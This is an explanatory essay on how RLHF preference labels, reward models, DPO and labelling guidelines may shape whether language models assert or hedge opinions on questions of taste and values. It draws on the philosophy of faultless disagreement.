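# Preference data and confident opinion on subjective questions

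## How preference labels train a language model

Preference data are records of which answers people liked better. A developer shows a person, called a rater, two or more answers that a language model gave to the same prompt, and the rater picks the best one. The stored pick is a preference label. Developers gather tens of thousands of these labels, sometimes far more, and use them to change how their models answer. This process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It follows a much larger round of training in which the model learns to predict text, mostly from the internet. That first round gives the model a lot of knowledge but no settled way of using it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should know about the misconception but should not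 repeat it in half of its answers on the subject.

Some prompts have no correct answer that a rater could look up. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Is a hot dog a sandwich?" with two answers. One says yes, because meat in a split roll is a sandwich. The other opens with a pair of emojis and says it depends on individual beliefs. The rater has to choose between them on some basis other than correctness. A single choice has little effect, but developers train models on thousands of them, across all sorts of prompts. Traits that the preferred answers tend to share can become habitual in the model's answers, including its answers to questions about films or abortion.

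### Collecting the labels

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used preference labels to train InstructGPT, and later work still follows its outline. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Then, for each of some 33,000 prompts, most of them typed in by OpenAI's customers, the team sampled four to nine answers from its models and had a contractor rank them. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. Nearly half the prompts asked for a piece of writing, and only about an eighth were open questions. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

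Many teams ask raters which answer they prefer and by how much. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, shows an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that runs from "A is far better" to "B is far better", with no midpoint for ties. Before training, teams commonly reduce each judgement to one chosen answer and one rejected answer, which discards most of this detail. Meta tried using the strength of preference when it trained Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after the gains shrank. So a rater who slightly prefers "yes" to "it depends" usually leaves the same record as one who strongly prefers it.

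The chosen answer is also only better than the one it was paired with, and both may be poor. If both answers to the hot dog question had hedged, a developer could learn nothing about hedging from the rater's choice, however strongly the rater felt. Movva and colleagues therefore separate the preferences that a dataset could measure, given how its paired answers differ, from the preferences that the raters expressed. What a dataset could measure depends entirely on how the developer generated the answers.

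### The Bradley–Terry formula

Raters cannot read every answer that a model will produce during training. Developers get round this with a reward model, which is a second model that they train on the preference labels until it can give any answer a numerical score. They usually build it from a language model, adding a small final layer that outputs a single number. To get from choices to numbers they need some rule that connects the two, and the standard one is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

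P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Here A and B are two answers to the same prompt, r_A and r_B are their scores, and P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater who sees both will pick A. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. If the scores are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the probability is one half.

Suppose raters pick "yes" over "it depends" 75% of the time. Then 1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)) must equal 4/3, so exp(-(r_A - r_B)) is 1/3, and the gap r_A - r_B is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. A 90% win rate would need a gap of about 2.20. Lambert points out that only the gap matters, because adding five points to both scores leaves every probability unchanged. A score of 2 therefore means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the scale by shifting the scores so that the answers their contractors wrote averaged zero.

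Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model scores "yes" 1.10 higher than the other answer, the penalty is 0.29 when the rater chose "yes" and 1.39 when the rater did not. If three picks in four go to "yes", the average penalty is 0.56, the lowest that any gap in scores can produce. A gap of zero would raise it to 0.69, and an overconfident gap of 3 would raise it to 0.80. The fitted scores therefore reproduce the raters' split, which doesn't establish whether a hot dog is a sandwich.

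Real datasets rarely contain many picks on the same pair of answers, though. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) ask why a formula they trace to matching players in games should work on text, when each answer is compared with so few others. They give a partial theoretical justification by proving how fast such reward models converge as data accumulate. In practice the reward model has to generalise. It scores a new answer by its resemblance to answers that won or lost on other prompts, so a pick about hot dogs can affect an answer about Hitchcock.

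The formula also makes an assumption that fits subjective questions badly. According to *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), the standard formulation assumes that every answer has one fixed but unknown reward, and that labels give evidence of it. If 60% of raters always want a straight answer about hot dogs and 40% always want a qualified one, the reward model will learn a gap of about 0.41 in favour of the straight answer. It would learn the same gap if every rater chose the straight answer 60% of the time, so the reward doesn't show that the raters are split into two camps. Economists can justify putting a person's preferences on a single scale only if those preferences satisfy certain axioms. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert argues that essentially none of these axioms hold in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on framing and can be circular.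 He still calls the formula a useful approximation, and developers continue to use it. NVIDIA used it for the model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), with a reward model built from a 72-billion-parameter language model.

### From scores to behaviour

Once the developer has a reward model, it can train the language model without further input from raters. In the InstructGPT setup, a program draws a prompt, the language model answers, and the reward model scores the answer. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats over many prompts. The team could also collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers and fit a new reward model to them.

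Left to itself this procedure would push the model towards strange text that happens to score well, since the reward model is only accurate on the kind of answers it was fitted to. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the earlier, fine-tuned model. For a single answer, the quantity to maximise is

r - β × log(p_new / p_old)

where r is the answer's score, p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, p_old is the probability that the earlier model gave to it, and β is a number that the developer picks to set how much drift costs. Doubling an answer's probability costs 0.69 times β.

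Rafailov and colleagues give an exact formula for the best solution to this trade-off. It multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. With β at 1 and the earlier gap of 1.10, the odds of the model answering "yes" rather than "it depends" triple. With a smaller β, the same gap multiplies the odds by more, so a modest preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

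Rafailov and colleagues then rearranged this relation to express an answer's score in terms of the best model's probabilities, as β × log(p_new / p_old) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That last term is impractical to calculate because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. A developer can therefore replace the scores with the language model's own probabilities and train on the pairs directly, with no separate reward model. This method is called direct preference optimization, or DPO. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly count for more.

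DPO makes the chosen answer more likely only relative to the rejected one. Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* that the chosen answer can become less likely during DPO, as long as the rejected answer's likelihood falls faster. So a developer could train on many pairs in which "yes" beat "it depends" and end up with a model that gives both answers less often and some other answer more often. Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, among the models whose developers used DPO. He thinks DPO can produce a solid model, but not the best one.

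### AI judges in place of raters

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000. Much preference data therefore comes from AI judges, which are language models prompted to compare answers in place of human raters. Lambert reproduces a well-known judge prompt written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to disregard the order and length of the answers, and to finish with a verdict for A, for B or for a tie. It gives no instructions for questions that have no correct answer, so a judge comparing the two hot dog answers could treat "it depends" as either accurate or unhelpful.

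*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) showed early on that a large part of the training could use AI labels. The team, at Anthropic, wrote around ten principles in plain language. They then gave a model a prompt with two answers and asked, as a multiple-choice question, which answer better satisfied one of the principles. The model's choices became the labels for harmlessness, human raters still supplied the labels for helpfulness, and the team trained one reward model on both. Lambert reports that strong models now label most DPO data. The balance between human and AI labels in the latest commercial models is not public.

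Some recent systems combine features of a reward model and a judge. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a large open model, partly on human judgements, to reason in words about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring each from 1 to 5 and ranking the pair from 1 to 6. The language model being trained then wrote 16 answers to every prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 comparisons per prompt, so NVIDIA arranged the answers in a circle and compared each with the next, which took 16. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), it compared every pair. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several studies in which reward models that reason generalise better than plain Bradley–Terry scoring, but Lambert writes that they tend to trail existing reward models on the standard tests.

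### What the label leaves out

Suppose four raters compare two replies to the question of whether a hot dog is a sandwich, and all choose "yes" over "it depends". The first believes that hot dogs are sandwiches and likes that the reply agrees. The second has no view but wanted an answer. The third dislikes the emojis in the other reply, and the fourth thought that reply was too short. The dataset now holds four identical rows, so neither a person nor a reward model fitted to them can tell whether "yes" won for its content, its tone, its length or its agreement with the rater. Lambert describes the reward model as combining helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste into one number, along with the rater's culture and the design of the screen.

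Movva and colleagues stress that a reward model can accurately predict which answers raters choose without showing why they choose them. They add that a model can learn a feature of an answer even if that feature didn't cause raters' choices. For example, if answers with emojis happened to hedge more often than answers without them, raters' dislike of emojis alone could train a model to stop hedging.

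Besides ranking outputs, OpenAI's contractors marked whether each output they assessed from the finished models expressed an opinion or a moral judgement. The team did not use these marks to fit the reward model, and outputs that expressed either were too rare for it to compare its models on them.

The hot dog question is one example of a much larger class of prompts, which ask about taste, values or politics. On these prompts, do preference labels favour answers that assert an opinion over answers that hedge, meaning they are worded to lower the speaker's commitment? A model can also avoid a flat "yes" by offering an opinion as one view among several, setting out both sides, or declining to take a position. A rater who dislikes one of these may accept another.

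## What confidence means when a question has no agreed answer

How confident an answer should sound depends partly on what could show it to be wrong. Four questions about films illustrate this. How much of the *Citizen Kane* script did Orson Welles write? Should governments ban films that glorify violence? Is *Vertigo* better than *Citizen Kane*? Which of the two should I watch tonight?

The script question concerns an unsettled fact. Welles wrote some definite share of the script, and a historian who finds the surviving evidence thin has good reason to hedge. Whether to ban violent films is a value dispute, because people who agree about what such films do to audiences can still disagree about how much free expression matters. Comparing the two films is a matter of taste. The question about tonight is a request for a recommendation, and a good one depends on the user's circumstances, such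 as whether they have seen either film or will be watching with a child. "It depends" is a reasonable start to that answer if the speaker then says what it depends on.

All of these questions except the script question are subjective, which means informed people can disagree on them without anyone having a fact wrong. Real prompts often mix factual and subjective questions. A user who asks about banning violent films probably also wants to know whether they make people violent. Evidence bears on that second question, so a model could be confident in one sentence and tentative in the next. The hot dog question is harder to classify, because the people arguing know enough about hot dogs but disagree about what the word "sandwich" covers.

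### Calibration

A speaker is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In symbols:

P(correct | stated confidence p) = p

A speaker is calibrated if, of all the answers it gives with confidence p, a proportion p are correct. Suppose a model answers 200 factual questions, half with a stated confidence of 90% and half with 60%. It is calibrated if it gets 90 of the first hundred right and 60 of the second. If it gets only 70 of the first hundred right, it is overconfident. Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A model that gave 75% confidence for all 200 answers and got 150 right would also be calibrated, but users couldn't tell its safer answers from its riskier ones. Developers with an answer key can measure all of this, and some training methods reward it.

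Suppose a model is 90% confident that *Vertigo* is better than *Citizen Kane*. To test its calibration, someone would have to gather a hundred claims it made with that confidence and count the correct ones, but there is no agreed way to decide which are correct. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models to assign blame in 2,939 personal disputes from Reddit. They note that "correctness" is undefined for such judgements, so a changed verdict can't be dismissed as noise around a true answer. They could still measure consistency, and found that the models changed their verdicts about 4 to 13% of the time when asked again about an unaltered story. Even if a model always gave the same verdict, there would be no agreed rate of correct answers to compare with its confidence.

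"Most critics rank *Vertigo* higher" can be checked by polling the critics. If a model makes a hundred claims like that with 90% confidence, about 90 should be true. "You'd probably prefer *Vertigo*" can also be tested, since the user can watch both films and report back. A reward model's estimate that raters will pick one answer over another 75% of the time is testable too. These are all forecasts about people, and a model can accurately predict which film people will prefer without having any view about which is better.

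### Four ways to answer

A model that doesn't want to retreat to what critics think has several ways of dealing with the film question itself.

| Kind of answer | Example | What it commits the speaker to |
|---|---|---|
| Flat assertion | "*Vertigo* is the better film." | A ranking, put as a fact about the films. Anyone who ranks *Citizen Kane* higher contradicts it. |
| Owned opinion | "I think *Vertigo* is better, because its second half changes what the first half meant." | The same ranking as the speaker's own view, plus a reason that others can dispute. |
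| Balanced answer | "Admirers of *Vertigo* praise its portrait of obsession. Admirers of *Citizen Kane* praise its structure and camerawork." | Claims about what people value in each film, but no ranking. |
| Declined opinion | "I don't take sides on which film is better." | Nothing about the films. |

Hedging is separate from the choice among these four. A speaker can hedge a flat assertion ("*Vertigo* is perhaps the better film") or an owned opinion ("I think I prefer *Vertigo*, but I'm not sure"). A balanced answer can state with complete confidence that people disagree and why. But it implies that the views it presents are worth including, which would be misleading if the question had a plain factual answer.

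"I think" can be confusing because it has two uses. In "I think the shop shuts at six", it signals that the speaker may be wrong. In "I think *Vertigo* is better, and I'll tell you why", it marks the opinion as the speaker's own, and they may hold it very firmly. "I prefer *Vertigo*" commits the speaker to less than either, since it reports a preference and would be true even if *Vertigo* were a bad film.

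### Can a flat assertion of taste be wrong?

Two people have watched *Vertigo* and *Citizen Kane* several times and thought carefully about them. One concludes that *Vertigo* is better and the other that *Citizen Kane* is. This may be what Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, calls a faultless disagreement, in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither is at fault. His own example is Matisse against Picasso, and he believes that most people think such cases exist.

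He then gives a short proof that either the admirer of *Citizen Kane* or the admirer of *Vertigo* has made a mistake. If *Vertigo* is better, the admirer of *Citizen Kane* believes something untrue, and if it isn't, the admirer of *Vertigo* does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake either way. Much of the philosophy of taste consists of attempts to accept this argument or find the step that fails.

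Realists about taste hold that when two people disagree about whether something is tasty, one of them is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which, so flat assertions of taste are often errors. Kölbel objects that people don't treat disagreements about taste this way. Two people who count different numbers of chairs in a room assume that someone has miscounted and count again, but they don't look for a mistake when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty. A milder realist might say that both people did everything they should have done and one of them still ended up with a false belief. Kölbel finds this puzzling, because a thinker whose methods could go wrong like that should have been more cautious and not formed a view. If he is right, this kind of realism implies that declining to give an opinion is the sensible answer to most questions of taste.

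MacFarlane (2014), in *Assessment Sensitivity*, adds an argument from how people talk. People who like a food that others hate rarely doubt their own judgment, whereas someone who sees red where everyone else sees green will start to wonder about the lighting or their own eyes. MacFarlane writes that it would be bizarre to say "I'm not sure whether espresso is tasty, but I hate how it tastes." A realist could reply that people are overconfident. MacFarlane considers a study by Justin Kruger and David Dunning in which students who scored in the bottom quarter on a grammar test placed themselves, on average, around the sixtieth percentile. Most people might be equally bad at judging what is tasty and not know it. But children pick up the word from parents who say "tasty!" over food that the child enjoys, and MacFarlane finds it hard to believe that they learn a word for some obscure property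 that they can't reliably detect. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, defends realists on a different point, arguing that their account of what taste claims mean is compatible with the faultless disagreement found in these cases.

Contextualists say instead that the two people don't really disagree. On the simplest version, "this is tasty" means "this is tasty to me", so both speakers can be right. A flat assertion of taste is then an error only if the speaker is wrong about their own tastes. But people do seem to contradict each other about taste. In *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, Lasersohn (2005) points out that if John says "I'm a doctor", Mary can't sensibly reply "No, I'm not a doctor", but if he says the chili is tasty, she can sensibly reply "No, it's not".

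The contextualist can reply that John is speaking for a group, so "tasty" means tasty to everyone at the table, and Mary's dislike would refute him. MacFarlane answers that John should then back down as soon as he learns that Mary dislikes the chili, but people often keep insisting that the food is tasty.

A more promising reply is that the quarrel is partly about standards. Barker (2013) suggests that calling something tasty helps to fix a vague standard, much as calling someone tall helps to fix how tall a person must be to count as tall. Two people arguing about *Vertigo* could then be negotiating over what should matter in a film. Lasersohn doubts that any account of this kind is enough. If an onlooker reports that John thinks roller coasters are fun and Mary thinks they aren't, the reported disagreement is about roller coasters, not about the word "fun" or the standard for applying it.

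Relativists try to keep both intuitions, that the two people disagree and that neither is at fault. In standard theories of meaning, a claim is true or false relative to a time and a possible world, which is a complete way things might be. Lasersohn adds a third element, an individual he calls the judge. "The chili is tasty" can be true with John as judge and false with Mary as judge, at the same time and in the same world. Two claims contradict each other if no combination of judge, time and world makes both true. "The chili is tasty" and "the chili is not tasty" therefore contradict each other, even though each can be true with its own speaker as judge.

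Kölbel reaches a similar position by revising the rule about mistakes that his proof relied on. Under the revised rule, it is a mistake to believe something that isn't true from one's own perspective. People can still be wrong in this sense. In his example, Bob thinks Grace Kelly was prettier than the actress Mai Zetterling, but he may have forgotten what Zetterling looked like, and another look at her picture could change his mind.

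MacFarlane's *Comments on Lasersohn* (2006) argues that contradictory claims are not enough for disagreement. Abe says at 8 am that the sun is up, and Ben says at 11 pm that it isn't. On theories that let the truth of a claim vary with time, they have contradicted each other, yet they plainly don't disagree. MacFarlane concludes that truth must also depend on who is assessing the claim. By his account, people who once loved a food and now hate it should take back their earlier statement that it was tasty. His *Précis of Assessment Sensitivity* explains that contextualists and relativists typically agree about when a person may make an assertion but differ about when the person must retract it. A flat assertion of taste can thus be proper when someone makes it and still need withdrawing later. Whether ordinary speakers follow such a rule is disputed.

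According to Lasersohn, people usually judge by their own tastes, but they can also speak from someone else's point of view, as when a father says the merry-go-round was fun and means fun for his two-year-old. They can also speak from no one's point of view. Lasersohn argues that "roller coasters are fun" then has no definite truth value, and it seems that nobody could be justified in asserting it. This fits the balanced answer well. A model meant to answer from no one's point of view can report what different people like, but relativism doesn't justify adding that *Vertigo* is better.

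### Better and worse judges

The eighteenth-century philosopher Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, gives a case in which nobody believes the proverb that it is fruitless to dispute about tastes. Anyone who ranked the poet John Ogilby alongside Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. Hume explains such cases with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. One likes it apart from a hint of leather, the other apart from a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them. Both were right, because the emptied cask has an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

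Some people notice real qualities that others miss. For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of ideal critics, who have good sense and delicate taste, have practised on the art in question, have compared many works, and are free of prejudice. He admits that it is hard to say how to recognise these critics, but argues that whether someone has these qualities is a question of fact, even if people dispute the answer.

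On Hume's view, an unqualified statement of taste can be wrong, and so can a balanced answer. A model that presented Ogilby and Milton as equals would mislead its reader. Hume's view also gives a model some basis for calibrating its confidence. If the critics in a poll are good judges, "most critics rank *Vertigo* higher" is evidence about the film, whereas a simple contextualist would treat it only as evidence about the critics.

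Hume doesn't think good judges can settle every disagreement, though. Some differences in taste come from temperament or from the customs of an age and country, and neither side is at fault. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard could show that any of these preferences is mistaken. Hume also notes that people readily treat tastes as equal when the works are close in merit. *Vertigo* and *Citizen Kane* are plausibly such a pair. If so, it claims too much to say flatly that either is better, though one can still say flatly that *Vertigo* is better than some forgettable thriller.

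Hume's tolerance of differing tastes doesn't extend to morals. He considers it a real flaw in a poem when ancient poets describe cruelty without condemning it, and thinks people who are confident of their moral standard are right to guard it. Kölbel, by contrast, lists moral value among the topics on which faultless disagreement might be possible. Lasersohn deliberately leaves open whether "good" and "beautiful" work like "tasty". An argument that calling chili tasty is harmless therefore needs further support before it applies to a contested question such as abortion.

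### Speaking without having tasted

If someone says that the lobster rolls are tasty, listeners will assume that the speaker has eaten them. Ninan (2014), in *Taste Predicates and the Acquaintance Inference*, calls this the acquaintance inference. "The lobster rolls are not tasty" also suggests that the speaker has tried them. The inference is hard to cancel, so "The lobster rolls are tasty, but I've never tasted them" sounds wrong. But it disappears when the speaker says "the lobster rolls are probably tasty" or "those lobster rolls must be tasty – everyone is ordering them".

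Ninan's first explanation was that people should assert only what they know, and that knowing whether a food is tasty normally takes tasting it. In *An Expressivist Theory of Taste Predicates*, Ninan (2023) argues that this explanation is incomplete. A party guest who has tried two desserts and lost track of which was which can say that either the crème caramel or the panna cotta is delicious. Listeners infer that the guest has tasted at least one of them, but the guest doesn't know which one is delicious, and the earlier account doesn't predict the inference. Ninan now favours the idea that people who call food delicious express their liking for it, which they can't have without tasting it. Listeners make the same kind of inference about things other than food. They normally assume, for example, that a person who calls the film *Monsieur Hulot's Holiday* hilarious has seen it.

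A language model that flatly states that lobster rolls are tasty suggests that it has eaten one, which is a problem whichever theory of truth is correct. Phrasing the claim as a personal opinion can make this worse, because "I love these lobster rolls" claims the experience outright. A hedge can therefore be more accurate from a model than from a diner. A diner who hates espresso has no reason to be unsure whether it is tasty, but a model that has only read about espresso has a good reason to say "probably", or to say that most people who like strong coffee enjoy it.

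This argument is weaker for questions about quality than for questions about enjoyment. A referee pointed out to Lasersohn that people sometimes defer to wine experts. He replied that they defer on whether a wine is good, and that it would be unusual for someone who disliked a wine to call it tasty because an expert did. Likewise, a model trained on decades of criticism may have grounds to say that *Vertigo* is an important film, but not that it is gripping. It can also give reasons that anyone can check against the film, such as how the second half changes the meaning of the first.

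### Humility, vagueness and evasion

Epistemic humility means claiming no more confidence than one's evidence supports. A person who has seen only *Vertigo* shows it by admitting that they can't compare it with *Citizen Kane*. Watching *Citizen Kane* would give them the evidence they lack, but vagueness remains even when all the evidence is available. In an example Lasersohn takes from Barker's earlier work, everyone already knows exactly how tall the physicist Richard Feynman was, so calling him tall tells them only how tall the speaker thinks someone must be to count as tall. Whether a hot dog is a sandwich similarly depends on what counts as a sandwich. A useful answer would be that it is one if any filling in bread counts, but isn't if a sandwich needs two separate slices.

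An evasive speaker has a view, or could easily form one, but words the answer to avoid giving it. "It depends on individual beliefs" might be humble, a response to vagueness, or evasive, and a listener can't tell which from the words alone. Asking whether the speaker says what the answer depends on, and whether learning more would change the answer, can help. Declining to give an opinion need not be evasive if the speaker does so openly and gives the reason, such as a company's rules.

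van Nuenen and Sachdeva drew a similar line when they studied the written reasoning of models that think at length before answering. Two people marked whether each model's re-checking was strong, with a real chance of changing its verdict, or weak, meaning surface hedging without real reconsideration. Their labels matched 89.5% of the time. They had the model's reasoning in front of them, however, while a rater who compares two finished answers may see only the hedges.

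To measure hedging in thousands of answers, researchers often count words. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted strengtheners such as "clearly", "obviously", "definitely" and "certainly", and hedges such as "seems", "appears", "perhaps" and "possibly". Their score is the number of strengtheners minus hedges, per 100 words. A 50-word explanation with one "clearly" and two uses of "perhaps" would score −2.

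Such a score is easy to compute and reproduce, but it measures only one of the behaviours that matter here. None of the four example answers about *Vertigo* in the table contains any of those eight words, so on these words alone the answer that flatly asserts an opinion and the one that declines to give one would both score zero. "It's clearly a matter of taste" would count as confident, though it ranks neither film. "*Vertigo* is perhaps the greatest film ever made" would count as tentative.

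Telling a balanced answer from a refusal requires someone to read it, and readers don't always agree. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people sort 100 free-form replies to the Reddit disputes, many chosen for their ambiguity, into five verdicts. The two agreed on 66.1%. One of the hardest distinctions was between "no one is at fault", which is a judgement, and a reply that gives no verdict or asks for more information. When the only question was whether the reply blamed the person telling the story, agreement rose to 88.7%.

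## What labelling instructions say about opinion, taste and uncertainty

Developers usually give raters written instructions, which can determine whether raters choose "it depends" over "yes". A strong preference for or against hedged answers in a dataset may therefore come from the developer's guidelines rather than the raters' own tastes.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) divides labelling instructions into two kinds. Under descriptive instructions, raters give their own view, so the labels work like a survey. Prescriptive instructions require raters to apply a set standard, whether or not they agree with it. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones.

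### Asking for a view or setting a standard

Röttger and colleagues tested the difference by having 60 people each mark 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They asked 20 of them, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" They asked another 20 whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and gave them detailed guidelines. The remaining 20 answered the same question with only a short definition. On average, raters agreed with each other on 73.9% of posts when asked for their feelings, 93.7% with the detailed guidelines and 72.5% with the short definition.

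Raters who mostly give the same label will often agree by luck, so the raw percentages are flattering. A statistic called Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Raters asked for their feelings would agree about 67% of the time by chance, so their kappa was only 0.20. The detailed guidelines raised kappa to 0.78, but the short definition left it at 0.15. Raters given the short definition also disagreed about much the same posts as those asked for their feelings, and Röttger and colleagues infer that they fell back on their own views. A developer who tells raters only to choose the more "helpful" answer should probably expect them to do the same.

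Suppose raters compare "*Vertigo* is the better film" with a balanced answer. If the developer asks which they prefer, an admirer of *Vertigo* may pick the flat assertion because they agree with it, and an admirer of *Citizen Kane* may reject it because they disagree. The labels then reflect raters' opinions of the films as well as the kind of answer they like. If the instructions require answers about taste to set out both sides, everyone who follows them will pick the balanced answer, whichever film they prefer. The developer can train a consistent model on those labels but can't learn from them which kind of answer people like.

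Disagreement also means different things under the two approaches. With a fixed standard, a split between raters is a problem to solve, because someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear. When raters give their own views, a split may reflect different tastes or a careless click, and the labels alone aren't enough to tell which. Descriptive labelling also needs many raters if the aim is to represent a population. Röttger and colleagues cite a project on toxic language that collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 examples.

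Outsiders can read prescriptive guidelines and object to them. But someone has to choose the standard, and raters will use their own judgement wherever the guidelines have gaps. Röttger and colleagues don't consider either approach better in general, but they object to not choosing between them, which produces labels that are neither a survey of opinion nor a consistent application of one standard.

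### Early instructions from OpenAI and Anthropic

Ouyang and colleagues published part of the instructions OpenAI gave its contractors for InstructGPT. The contractors had to judge whether an output was helpful, truthful and harmless. Helpful outputs used clear language, answered the question the user meant to ask and didn't ramble. Truthful ones didn't invent facts or go along with a false premise. For difficult trade-offs, OpenAI suggested that contractors ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them.

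The published part of the instructions has no rule on hedging, personal opinions or questions of taste. OpenAI encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality, so a contractor could rank two otherwise equally good outputs as tied if one recommended tea and the other coffee. It also told contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A contractor who thought a hedged answer was more accurate but less useful could therefore have marked it down when labelling training data and up in the evaluations.

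Anthropic took a more descriptive approach to the early helpfulness data in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022), largely leaving crowdworkers to decide what "helpful" meant. The workers talked to a model and repeatedly chose the more helpful of two replies, with no rule about opinions or hedges. The scale had no midpoint, so a worker who saw two replies that differed only in stance had to lean towards one of them. Raters for PRISM, a later dataset with participants from many countries, also had no set standard for a good answer.

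OpenAI's instructions were more prescriptive than Anthropic's, but on questions of taste its contractors were in much the same position as the people who had the short definition of hate speech. The contractors knew that an answer should be helpful, but they had to decide for themselves whether "it depends" was a helpful answer.

### NVIDIA's guidelines

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes much fuller guidelines. NVIDIA created the dataset to train reward models, and the labelling company Scale AI assigned three to five raters to each pair of answers. Raters had to prioritise following the user's instructions, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity.

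In NVIDIA's instructions, hedging comes under correctness. If a question has no definitive answer, raters should prefer "the response which expresses uncertainty". This puts an appropriate hedge above good formatting and clear writing. But NVIDIA didn't distinguish between questions with too little evidence to settle them, such as how much of *Citizen Kane* Welles wrote, and questions of taste, so a rater could easily apply the rule to both.

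In one of the four published examples, the right answer is "it depends". A user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The two responses give 8 pm and 10 pm, and raters should reject both, because the correct time is 5 am the next day in winter and 4 am during daylight saving time. None of the four examples involves taste or politics, though the full guidelines contain more examples.

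Raters could choose "slightly better", "better" or "much better" for either response, or reject both as invalid, but they couldn't declare a tie. Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage them from staying neutral. If the difference came down to personal preference, raters had to choose "slightly better", and if the responses were tied in every other respect, they had to prefer the shorter one. Some raters still wrote in their explanations that the two responses were equal.

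NVIDIA's processing of the labels also affects what the dataset can show about taste. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar ratings, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. They discarded the pair if the three ratings were too far apart or the average rounded to zero. When exactly three people had rated a pair, these rules removed it whenever one of them favoured a different response from the other two. With four or five raters, the rules usually dropped a lone dissenter's rating and kept the pair.

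Suppose 60% of raters prefer a straight answer about hot dogs, 40% prefer a qualified one, and three randomly chosen raters label each pair by their own taste. All three will choose the straight answer 21.6% of the time and the qualified answer 6.4% of the time. NVIDIA's rules would discard the other 72% of pairs. The straight answer is preferred in 77% of the remaining pairs, and the gap in Bradley–Terry scores grows from 0.41 to 1.22. Removing disagreement makes sense when disagreement is mostly error, but on a question of taste it turns a modest majority into a large one. In the real dataset, removing disagreement raised raters' agreement from 0.49 to 0.88 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily.

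Wang and colleagues also had a language model check the raters' written reasons for 24 factors that might sway a rater. Only 5.9% of the reasons mentioned style, which included being friendly, funny or persuasive. Sycophantic factors, such as agreeing with the user's beliefs or matching the user's writing style, came up in 1.4%. Authoritativeness or assertiveness came up in 0.3%, about 20 of some 6,600 reasons. Factors close to NVIDIA's own criteria, such as relevance or truthfulness, came up in 90.1%. Wang and colleagues think this suggests that their guidance to focus on substance was effective.

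The guidelines probably affected what raters wrote. It is harder to tell whether they changed which responses raters chose, because no comparison group worked without them. A rater drawn to a confident answer might sincerely describe it as clear or informative. The language model classified 64% of the reasons as discussing how informative the responses were and 38% as discussing how well written they were, and either kind of reason could partly reflect a liking for confidence.

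### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) distinguishes several kinds of question. The model should follow the evidence on whether the Earth is flat. If a user likes anchovy ice cream and asks the model's opinion of it, the model should chat casually and respect the user's taste. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. This neutrality does not extend to fundamental human rights, so the model should plainly call slavery wrong.

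In the sample answers, a model asked whether it believes in affirmative action may say it has no opinion and offer to present different perspectives, or it may call the topic complex and summarise both sides. OpenAI accepts either approach on a contested question, but not a refusal to discuss the subject, which it regards as a kind of agenda. It also rejects false balance, so a model asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports should say yes rather than survey different views.

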